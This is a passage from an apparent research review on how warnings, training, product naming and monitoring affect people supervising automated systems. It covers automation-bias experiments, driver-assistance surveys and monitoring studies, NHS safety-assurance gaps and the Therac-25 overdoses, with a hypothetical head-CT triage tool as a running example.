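Placing a label prominently on the product helped (0.32), while an eye-catching picture that didn't frighten anyone had almost no effect (0.03). The largest effect, 0.49, came from mentioning the warning beforehand in advertising or other material, although only six results with 622 people support it. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a short talk about older bleeds before the notice appears on the screen. The average effect was much the same in field experiments (0.31) as in laboratory experiments with an unwarned comparison group (0.32), so the laboratory setting doesn't seem to have exaggerated the effect of labels.

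### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

A shopper reads a label and then uses the product for a few minutes, but an operator has to stay alert for years to a machine's mistakes, and most of the time there are none. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine. That person gets less practice at the task than before, and people are poor at watching for long periods when almost nothing happens.

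A better model makes this worse because each radiologist sees fewer of its misses. If the model misses 25 bleeds a year at a hospital with ten radiologists, each radiologist would encounter two or three of them a year. If version 4.0 misses 0.3% of bleeds, each will encounter a missed bleed about once in seven years.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two related problems. Complacency means monitoring a machine too loosely, and it arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when a radiologist leaves an unflagged bleed until morning. A commission error is following the machine's wrong advice, such as reporting a bleed that isn't there because the machine flagged one.

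Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues which shows that expertise can give people little protection against an AI system's errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A real product would probably be wrong less often, but rarer errors might be even harder to catch.

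### Being told about failures and seeing them

Experience might reduce automation bias even if instructions can't prevent it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, but later excluded one for not following the procedure. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid's work by calling up readings such as tank levels and gas flows, and they also had two other small tasks to do.

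On the first day, the students practised finding faults by hand. On the second, the researchers told them all that the aid could fail and that they should check it. The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for half of the students. For the other half, it failed to report two of the ten, and the experimenter told these students which faults they had caught.

The test followed on the same day and lasted 100 minutes. The aid worked correctly for nine faults, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

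| Result | Only told that the aid could fail | Also saw it miss faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Everyone had received the same warning, but most of those given only the warning overlooked the first missed fault. They did almost as well as the other group on the second, apparently because they had learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. In a hospital, that first failure could harm a patient.

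The groups were very small. The 18% is two people out of 11. The other group should have had 12 people, but no whole number of people out of 12 makes 80%, so that percentage must leave someone out. The difference at the first failure is still large enough to be convincing, but the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

Seeing the aid miss faults didn't help anyone recognise the wrong diagnosis. Most of the people who followed that diagnosis had checked only some of the relevant readings, but about a fifth had checked every reading they needed to prove it wrong. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, had the opposite design and a matching result. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't do any more checking when the aid was silent.

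So the training helped people only with the kind of failure they had seen. A practice set of unflagged scans with older bleeds might teach radiologists to check unflagged scans more carefully, but it wouldn't prepare them for a flag on the wrong patient. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function of the aid.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they encountered. They too report that failures strongly influenced what people did afterwards.

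### The same limits with a different emphasis

Developers also influence operators through product names and advertising. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) gave 90 drivers information about a system that steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways but needs constant supervision. Half learned about "AutonoDrive", in materials that stressed the system's capabilities and convenience. The other half learned about "DriveAssist", in materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both names referred to Cadillac's Super Cruise, and both sets of materials contained the same safety information. Each driver then used the system for about 35 minutes on a real motorway, with a researcher in the passenger seat.

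| Result | "DriveAssist" | "AutonoDrive" |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system doesn't respond to vehicles alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to retake the wheel when the system switched off | 6% | 23% |

All but two of the 90 drivers knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over. The groups differed in what they thought would happen if they didn't. Before driving, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the system would avoid a crash in each of the eight situations the researchers described, and more willing to eat or hold a phone while using it. After the drive, 42% of this group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, but the group still overestimated its abilities.

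The difference in how quickly drivers retook the wheel was not statistically significant, and the researcher sometimes told slow drivers to take over. Singer and Jenness also changed the name and the materials together, so they can't say how much the name alone contributed. A German simulator study that they cite, by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, found clearer effects on safety. Drivers who had read trust-promoting material looked away from the road for longer, reacted more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash.

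Singer and Jenness also compared teaching methods, giving a third of the drivers a booklet, a third a video and a third a demonstration on the road. The demonstration group found their training more useful for learning how to switch the system on than the video group found theirs. They were also the least likely to retake the wheel within four seconds. They had seen the system work in person, while the better-prepared students in the spacecraft experiment had seen theirs fail. Showing radiologists ten scans that the head-CT tool flags correctly may likewise teach them to trust it.

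### Teaching people where a model errs

Tests show which cases a model tends to get wrong, so an AI developer can often give a more specific warning than "the system may fail". *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes software that looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on a model when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should rely on it. A language model describes each group in words, and new users learn the descriptions before they start. The researchers call this onboarding.

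They tried it on two tasks, with about 50 people recruited online for each version. In one, people decided whether a blurred street photograph contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. Everyone who worked with an AI first saw general information about its performance.

| Who decided, and with what help | Traffic lights correct | Exam questions correct |
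|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, general information only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, plus onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, plus advice on each case about whether to use the AI | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| The same, plus onboarding and advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

With general information only, people were no better at spotting traffic lights than they were alone. Onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, the only statistically significant improvement over general information in the table. It also cut the average time per photograph from 7.8 to 5.9 seconds. An alternative onboarding course, based on groups of cases picked by another algorithm, produced a smaller gain (to 80.4%) that could have been due to chance. The content of the lesson seems to matter, and good teaching can't make up for a developer's failure to identify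 the right weaknesses.

Onboarding did not help people answer the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI was too much better than the people at the task, and that its explanations often already showed when it was unsure. Knowing that a model is weak on a subject helps only people who can do better without it. A radiologist who knows that a model is weak on older bleeds can check the scan directly, so the traffic-light task is probably the closer comparison.

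Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested warnings attached to individual cases. They recruited 225 people online to detect fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds, in sessions of about 15 minutes. A third had no AI. Another third had a simulated AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. The rest had the same AI, plus a note on each of the ten cases, out of 30, that were of types the AI handled poorly, for example "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

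People who saw the notes did significantly better than people without an AI on the review and bird tasks, but their overall results were not significantly better in any task than those of people who had the AI without notes. The clearest benefit came with two similar woodpeckers. People who had the AI without notes identified these less accurately than people with no AI, because they trusted its wrong answers. The notes eliminated this drop in accuracy. With only 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed smaller benefits.

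### General notices and warnings about the case at hand

Most chatbots display a general notice that they can make mistakes, which gives people no more reason to check one answer than another. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a randomised trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". That would fit the spacecraft experiment, where a general warning didn't stop most people from overlooking the first failure. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, also reports that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

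Longer general training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. Half were offered the model's ordinary advice, and the other half were offered advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

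The physicians given ordinary advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, and they might have done worse, so it doesn't show that the course was useless.

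A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether warnings reduce automation bias. The 72 physicians, all trained in AI, could consult advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, on six cases. The advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each piece of advice, a score and a red, amber or green light. The light showed the average rating that three other language models had given the advice. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

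The trial tested the general figure and the light together, so either could have produced the result. The light seems the more likely cause, since it showed physicians which advice to doubt while they could still change their minds. It also doesn't require the developer to know the model's weak spots in advance. But if all the models tend to get the same cases wrong, the light may be green when the advice is wrong.

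Warning users on each case doesn't always help. In the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, people who got case-by-case advice without onboarding took six seconds longer per exam question, and their accuracy was about five points lower, although that drop could have been due to chance. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's real accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. If a tool shows "90% sure" on 100 scans and the score is accurate, ten of those scans are wrong, and a radiologist can't tell from the score which ones.

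Explanations don't reliably help people find the errors either. Other studies described there found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether or not it was right, while showing sources or inconsistencies made them less likely to accept wrong answers. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports a randomised study in which a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy and explanations only partly offset the drop.

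### Whether warnings make people reject good advice

A warning can do harm if it makes people distrust a machine that is usually right. Suppose an AI tool correctly diagnoses 95 of 100 scans, and a radiologist working without it would correctly diagnose 90. If a warning leads the radiologist to ignore the tool, they will make ten errors instead of the five they would make by accepting every diagnosis it gives.

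Suppose a general warning makes the radiologist ignore the tool on 20 scans, spread evenly over right and wrong advice. That removes one of the tool's five errors, but the radiologist misreads two of the 20 scans, so the total rises to six. A specific warning might cover ten scans that include four of the tool's five errors. The radiologist then misreads one of those ten and the tool gets one of the others wrong, for a total of two errors. A warning helps when it leads people to use their own judgment on cases where that judgment is better than the tool's.

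There is evidence for the objection. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compares several interventions that made people rely less on a language model when it was wrong, but didn't improve their ability to rely on it appropriately. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered questions with a language model that displayed how uncertain it was. Two of the three displays lowered people's average confidence in their own final answers, from 4.25 on a five-point scale without a display to 4.09 and 3.96. The drop didn't differ significantly between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

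Specific warnings have a better record. People who went through onboarding for the traffic-light task chose the AI's answer in 25.5% of cases, compared with 16.5% for those who hadn't. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, the notes about weak spots didn't make people less accurate on the other 20 cases, where the AI was nearly always right. If anything, people seemed to rely on the AI slightly more in those cases. The score in the 2026 physician trial covered three cases with good advice and three with bad, so any harm the warnings did in the cases with good advice was smaller than their benefit in the others.

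Warnings about other products can also have side effects, but don't always. UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* reports on a meta-analysis that found no sign of e-cigarette warnings encouraging people to smoke instead.

For the head-CT tool, the main drawback of a warning is delay, because every unflagged scan that a radiologist opens early makes another patient wait. An instruction to treat every unflagged scan as urgent would cancel the benefit of the queue. Limiting the instruction to patients over 65 with a recent fall keeps the delay down, but only if the referral mentions the fall.

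### How long the effect lasts

Most of these experiments ended within hours of the warning. The longer ones concern adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Singer and Jenness summarise two of them.

Beggiato and Krems gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of a driver-assistance system. One was accurate, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems it didn't have. The participants then drove in a simulator three times over six weeks. Beliefs about the system became more accurate in all three groups. Trust grew among those who had read the accurate description but fell among those who hadn't been told about the problems, and by the end they trusted the system least. This may reassure developers who worry that a list of limits will put customers off.

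In a later study, Beggiato and colleagues had 15 people drive the same route on real roads ten times over two months. The drivers' understanding of the system settled after about five drives, or three and a half hours. They tended to forget limits that they had learned about in training but never encountered while driving.

Singer and Jenness found a similar change after a single drive. Among people who had read the cautious DriveAssist materials, the share who wrongly expected the system to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. The drive had gone well, and nothing on the route had revealed this limitation.

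Experience therefore corrects a wrong belief only if people meet the failure and recognise it. A radiologist who leaves an unflagged bleed until morning may go off shift before anyone finds it, and will think the tool worked that night. The hospital could tell radiologists about every missed bleed found later, much as the experimenter in the spacecraft study told students which faults they had caught. It could also repeat the practice set of older bleeds from time to time, but none of these experiments tested how often people would need it.

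## Operators of systems in use: what they know and what they do

An experiment can show that a good warning works on the people who receive it, but not how many people receive one in ordinary life. Cars with driver assistance are a useful case to study because their owners have a manual, a seller who could explain the system, and years to learn its limits.

### What car owners know

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to American motoring clubs, has paid for several surveys of vehicle owners. For one, *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, McDonald, Carney and McGehee (2018) wrote to 10,000 registered owners of 2016 and 2017 models that came with at least three driver assistance systems. Between 10% and 16% responded, depending on the mailing, and 1,212 eligible owners completed the survey. Each answered multiple-choice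 questions about up to three systems in their own car, which gave about 500 answers per system.

| System | Knew its purpose | Knew how it works | Knew one of its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot monitor | 95% | 89% | 21% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 87% | 91% | 67% |
| Lane-departure warning | 81% | 81% | 73% |
| Forward-collision warning | 62% | 65% | 77% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 53% | 28% | 58% |

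The gap was widest for the blind-spot monitor. Nearly all owners knew what it was for, but only 21% knew that such systems aren't designed to detect vehicles passing at extremely high speed. Another 30% said they were unsure, and 28% thought the monitor was designed to detect motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians accurately. Among the owners who chose one of the three answers, 31% were right, which is about what random guessing would produce. Yet 89% of owners said they could explain to others how the monitor works, and 30% relied on it at least sometimes without checking the blind spot themselves.

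The scores also depend on how hard the wrong answers were to rule out. The 77% who correctly answered the question on the limits of forward-collision warning had only to reject the options that the system works best in glare or in rain and snow. The 29% who thought this system applies the brakes may have confused it with automatic emergency braking, which many of the same cars have. It is harder to excuse the 24% who believed adaptive cruise control can brake successfully in any situation once it has detected a vehicle ahead.

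Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,466 American drivers in August and September 2025 for *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. They invited 5,656 eligible people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 3,927 agreed. People who answer surveys for money may not resemble other drivers, and the sample had too few older people and too few whose education ended with high school.

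The drivers judged 28 statements about adaptive cruise control and lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. People who had recently bought a car got about 65% right for cruise control and 67% for lane centring. Because the statements were true or false, someone who knew nothing would get about half right. If buyers knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, then for cruise control:

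k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.65, so k = 0.30

On that assumption, they knew only three answers in ten. Some buyers probably held false beliefs instead of guessing. If so, buyers as a group knew more than three answers in ten, but got the rest wrong more often than they would have by guessing.

Asking people whether they understand a system is a poor substitute for testing them. Among buyers of cars with adaptive cruise control, 44% of those who bought new and 38% of those who bought used gave themselves the highest rating for understanding it, but the two groups' test scores were nearly the same. A hospital could make the same mistake if it ends a training session by asking radiologists whether they feel confident with the head-CT tool instead of testing them.

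### Manual, dealer or trial and error

In the 2018 survey, 48% of owners with adaptive cruise control had consulted the manual about it, 34% had learned by trial and error, and 25% hadn't looked for any information. Owners could give more than one source. Dealers had offered training to 45% of owners, and nearly nine in ten of those completed it, so lack of interest doesn't explain why most owners had no dealer training.

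Mason and colleagues found similar use of the manual seven years later. About half of buyers whose car had a manual had read about adaptive cruise control in it. Most buyers who tried to learn about the system did so by driving with it, and buyers said that driving contributed more to their understanding than any other source.

The researchers also asked what the seller had covered. These are the answers from buyers of cars with adaptive cruise control.

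| What the seller told them | New car | Used car |
|---|---|---|
| The car has the system | 67% | 54% |
| How to turn it on and off | 34% | 23% |
| The conditions it needs | 15% | 9% |
| When it may not work as expected | 12% | 6% |

Many more buyers remembered hearing about the switch than about the limits. Some had made their purchase almost five years earlier and may have forgotten the conversation, but forgetting would explain the difference only if it were very selective.

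New-car buyers heard more from sellers but scored no better on the test. Perhaps a few minutes of showroom talk teaches little, or perhaps sellers mentioned limits too rarely to make a difference. Either way, most owners depend on experience, but in the road studies by Beggiato and colleagues, drivers tended to forget limits they never encountered.

People who rent a car are in a similar position to the locum radiologist on a first night shift. Among renters who said their car had adaptive cruise control, 78% used it, but only 19% said anyone had mentioned it to them, and about 9% had read about it in the manual. Borrowers were somewhat better informed, since the lender is usually a relative or friend who knows the car. Renters who didn't realise the car had any assistance system weren't asked these questions, so renters overall could be even less well informed.

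Mason and colleagues then tested whether drivers would read about the systems when it was easy to do so. In the survey, 96% said they would want to learn about a car's systems in at least one situation, such as buying or renting one. Of those who wanted to learn when buying a new car, nearly half said they would spend more than 15 minutes on it. At the end of the survey, everyone got a link to a guide that took about five minutes to read. Only 11% opened it, and 4% looked at any of the information.

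The participants received the link to the guide at a bad time, when they had just spent about 20 minutes on the survey and had no car in front of them. The messages sent with the link can still be compared, because the researchers varied them randomly. Of the participants who got a plain thank-you, 14% opened the guide, compared with only 6% of those whose message included their own test score. Showing the score thus made people less likely to open the guide, though a developer might expect a poor score to send them to the manual.

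The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety is running a further survey of what drivers know. Its project summary, *Perceptions and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Vehicle Automation* (2026), gives an end date of mid-2027 and suggests repeating the survey regularly. Asking the same questions each time would show whether drivers' knowledge is improving. The surveys from 2018 and 2026 can't show this because they used different questions and chose participants differently.

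### Treating the car as self-driving

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, so the car controls its speed and steering while the driver supervises. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three such systems, about 200 for each. None of the three can safely drive without supervision, but IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

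IIHS suggests that design and marketing contributed to the differences. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television advertisements showed them clapping along to a song. The name "Autopilot" brings an airliner to mind, while "ProPILOT Assist" at least includes the word "assist". This agrees with the experiment by Singer and Jenness, in which people overestimated what Super Cruise could do after learning about it under a flattering name and from flattering materials.

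The survey alone couldn't establish that cause, because the owners differed too. Most Super Cruise owners were men and most were over 50, while about half of ProPILOT Assist owners were women. The survey also left out people who had tried a system and stopped using it, and they are probably warier. The summary doesn't give a response rate.

Drivers who are comfortable doing something may still know that a rule forbids it. Nearly all of Singer and Jenness's drivers knew that they had to watch the road. A Super Cruise owner may know this too but have decided, after a year without trouble, that the rule is overcautious.

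Drivers' trust in these systems has grown. Colorado Department of Transportation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation*, a summary of AAA Foundation research covering 2019 to 2025, reports that drivers came to see more assistive technology as safer and increasingly preferred partial automation. Some of that trust may be deserved, since the systems have improved, but the surveys of owners give no evidence that owners' knowledge of the systems' limits has kept up.

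### How drivers adapt to attention reminders

To supplement the manual, carmakers equip most partially automated cars to check drivers for signs of attention and warn those who don't show them. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how people respond to those warnings over time. They lent 14 volunteers a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and filmed them driving it. None had used partial automation before. Each got 30 minutes of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road, far more than a typical buyer gets from a dealer.

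At the time, Autopilot monitored the driver's attention with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none, the driver got a message to "apply slight turning force to steering wheel". If the driver didn't respond, the alerts became louder and more conspicuous. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed down and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the trip, which the researchers call a lockout.

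The volunteers drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) compares the first week with the fourth:

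- First reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%.
- Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles fell by 64%.

The film showed that, in the seconds around each warning, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before the alerts became unpleasant, and that nudging the wheel would stop the alerts. A carmaker that counted only escalations might therefore mistakenly conclude that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

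This limit came to light in cars already on sale. The sensor could detect a nudge of the wheel but not whether the driver was watching the road. About half of the warnings went to drivers who already had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough. The warning message made matters worse by asking drivers to apply turning force, which they did without necessarily watching the road. The head-CT developer could create the same problem by making radiologists tick a box marked "unflagged scans checked" before they go off shift. After a month, they would tick it out of habit, whether or not they had checked the scans.

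Fourteen people, 12 of them men, are too few to show how common this behaviour is among Tesla drivers. Autopilot also received software updates during the research, and IIHS reports that it now uses a camera facing the driver, so the figures describe an older version. The researchers can't say how much the changes affected safety. Several short glances away may be less dangerous than one long one, but if they come often enough, the attention between them is of little use.

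A study of another system had similar results. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by version. On highways, all three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, whose cars had improved attention reminders, were distracted more than 30% of the time from the start.

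The new reminders may not have caused that, because the researchers had also begun recruiting people who drove more on highways. Drivers also choose when to turn the system on, and they may choose quiet stretches where they would have picked up a phone anyway. That would explain some of the gap between assisted and unassisted driving, but it doesn't easily explain why distraction grew over the month. An earlier study, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, similarly found that a month with Pilot Assist more than doubled the likelihood that a driver would appear disengaged.

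Parasuraman and Manzey's work on complacency predicts this. The road studies also show that the tasks competing for an operator's attention can be unrelated to the job, such as using a phone while driving.

### How far English hospitals complete their safety assessments

Hospitals in England are supposed to assess health software in the setting where their staff will use it, as well as get a safety case from the manufacturer. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports on a study, led by Youssof Oskrochi and Elliott Roy-Highley, of how often this happens. In early 2025 they sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Of these, 204 replied and 178 provided at least some of the data, which covered 14,747 deployments. A product used at two hospital trusts counts as two deployments.

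The median organisation had full safety assurance for 25.6% of its products. More than 10,000 deployments, or 70%, had no documented assurance. Because the response rate was high, these figures are unlikely to reflect only a few careless trusts, although organisations without proper records may have been less able to answer.

Individual replies show how much trusts differ. CLCH's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems* (2025), from the community health trust for central London, lists 48 systems in use, 32 of which had safety case reports from both the manufacturer and the trust. DBTH (2025), the trust that runs the hospitals in Doncaster and Bassetlaw, answered a similar request by saying that it held no validated data and that the safety work was a small part of several people's jobs.

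Lack of staff is a likely reason. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* reports that, in a later analysis of replies from 211 organisations, each had on average the equivalent of 1.1 full-time clinical safety officers. The earlier count works out at about 83 products per organisation, or 75 for each full-time officer. An officer working 220 days a year would have about three days a year for each product, including updates. Organisations also face little pressure to catch up, because nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*.

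The count covers digital health products of every kind, so the rate for AI tools could be higher or lower. Staff may also have considered safety without documenting it. For example, a radiology department might have tried the head-CT tool on its own scans for a month without writing a safety case. But the local assessment is where someone should notice that the developer's argument depends on a radiologist always being on duty. Without that assessment, the person who writes the rota may never learn of this requirement, even though it is in the manual.

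These figures describe organisations and don't measure what clinicians know. A trust with both documents on file could still have radiologists who think an unflagged scan is clear.

### Unread, unknown or ignored

When an operator encounters a known limit, the instructions may have been poor, the operator may never have read them, or the operator may have known the limit and continued anyway. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the field evidence mostly can't distinguish between them. The AAA Foundation's surveys tested what owners knew and asked where they had learned it, but didn't observe their driving. Mueller and colleagues used cameras to record where drivers looked and what they did with their hands, which doesn't show what the drivers believed.

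Half of buyers read about adaptive cruise control in the manual, but it is unclear whether they understood the system better as a result, because Mason and colleagues compared buyers of new and used cars, not people who had read the manual and people who hadn't. Comparing the scores of readers and non-readers would help show whether the manual itself is at fault or the problem is getting the other half of buyers to open it. That comparison could still mislead, because people who read manuals may be more careful or more interested in cars to begin with.

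In a few cases one explanation is much more likely than the others. The blind-spot answers seem to reflect ignorance, since owners who chose an answer did no better than chance. The Tesla drivers had 90 minutes of training and then a reminder every few miles, so they very likely knew they had to pay attention. More information would probably help the owners but do little for the Tesla drivers.

The laboratory results support that distinction. Lack of knowledge seems to have limited people's performance in Mozannar and colleagues' traffic-light task, where onboarding helped, but not in the spacecraft simulation, where a general warning alone left most students unprepared for the first missed fault. Those sessions were too short to show how people adapt to a warning they see every day, as the Tesla drivers did when they began using theirs as a timer in less than a month.

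A hospital could distinguish between the three explanations more easily than a carmaker can, because the head-CT tool's software can record when each radiologist opens each scan. The hospital would ask every radiologist whether they had read the instructions and what a missing flag means, then compare the answers with how long unflagged scans of older patients with a recent fall had waited. If those who had read the instructions gave the wrong meaning, the developer should rewrite the instructions. If most had never seen them, the hospital should change how it trains new staff and locums. If radiologists gave the right meaning but still left those scans until last, better instructions or more training would probably not help, and the developer would have to change the queue.

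## Accident investigations: where the chain from analysis to operator broke

After a serious accident, investigators can compare the developer's hazard analysis with the manual, the operator's training and a recording of what the operator did. Researchers can rarely make this comparison using surveys of users.

Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot used machine learning to interpret the road. The Therac-25 radiation machine and the Boeing 737 MAX used conventional software, in which programmers wrote every rule. These two cases are still relevant because an AI developer could easily make the same assumptions as their developers did about the product and the people supervising it.

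### Therac-25: a fault tree without software errors

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat a tumour with electrons or with X-rays. In X-ray mode, an electron beam about 100 times as strong hit a target to produce X-rays, and a filter evened them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the strong beam came on while the target and filter were out of its path, the patient could receive a fatal dose in less than a second.

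*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, at hospitals in Georgia, Ontario, Texas and Washington State. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to guard against dangerous settings. AECL left out some of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

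AECL analysed the design with a fault tree in March 1983. The tree included computer failures, but apparently only those that started in the hardware. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left out any that remained. They put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹ and the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying either figure.

If the first figure was a rate per treatment, the 3/n formula gives the number of failure-free treatments AECL would have needed to support it:

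n ≈ 3 / (4 × 10⁻⁹) = 750 million

AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When the users questioned this, the manager explained that the figure was for hours of use.

A developer can analyse software faults without inventing a probability. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes an analysis that treated any combination of software faults as a single event. If the software caused the problem, the analysts didn't count on it to limit the harm. They didn't examine how or why the software might fail, but this approach at least makes a team look for protection outside the software.

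### Malfunction 54

In March 1986, an experienced operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription was for electrons. The operator corrected the letter and quickly pressed return through the remaining fields, which were correct. The screen showed that the settings matched and the beam was ready. But the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. This could leave the turntable in the electron position while the beam still had its X-ray settings.

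The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units of radiation instead of the 202 requested. The operator pressed "P" for "proceed", the normal response to a pause, and the machine fired again as the patient was getting up to find help. The operator was outside the shielded room and couldn't see or hear the patient, because the video screen was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 prescribed. The patient died five months later.

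The operator's manual did not mention the malfunction codes. A sheet on the side of the machine explained malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later said meant the dose was either too high or too low. Operators had also learned to expect harmless interruptions. On some days, one clinic had about 40 malfunctions that staff attributed to underdoses. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that they had learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

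A clear explanation of Malfunction 54 might have stopped the operator from pressing "P", but it couldn't have prevented the first dose, because the message appeared only after the beam had fired.

### What AECL told the hospitals

After the first overdose, in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers said it couldn't. After the second, in Ontario that July, AECL suspected a faulty switch but couldn't reproduce the failure. It modified the machines and claimed that its analysis showed at least a 100,000-fold improvement. AECL also wrote to American users, telling them to check part of the equipment by eye, but didn't mention that a patient had been hurt.

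The hospital in Yakima, Washington, wrote to AECL in January 1986 about a patient with unexplained skin damage. AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. AECL's analysis had claimed a 100,000-fold improvement without support, and the hospital's physicist later wrote that this claim had been a reason not to suspect the machine.

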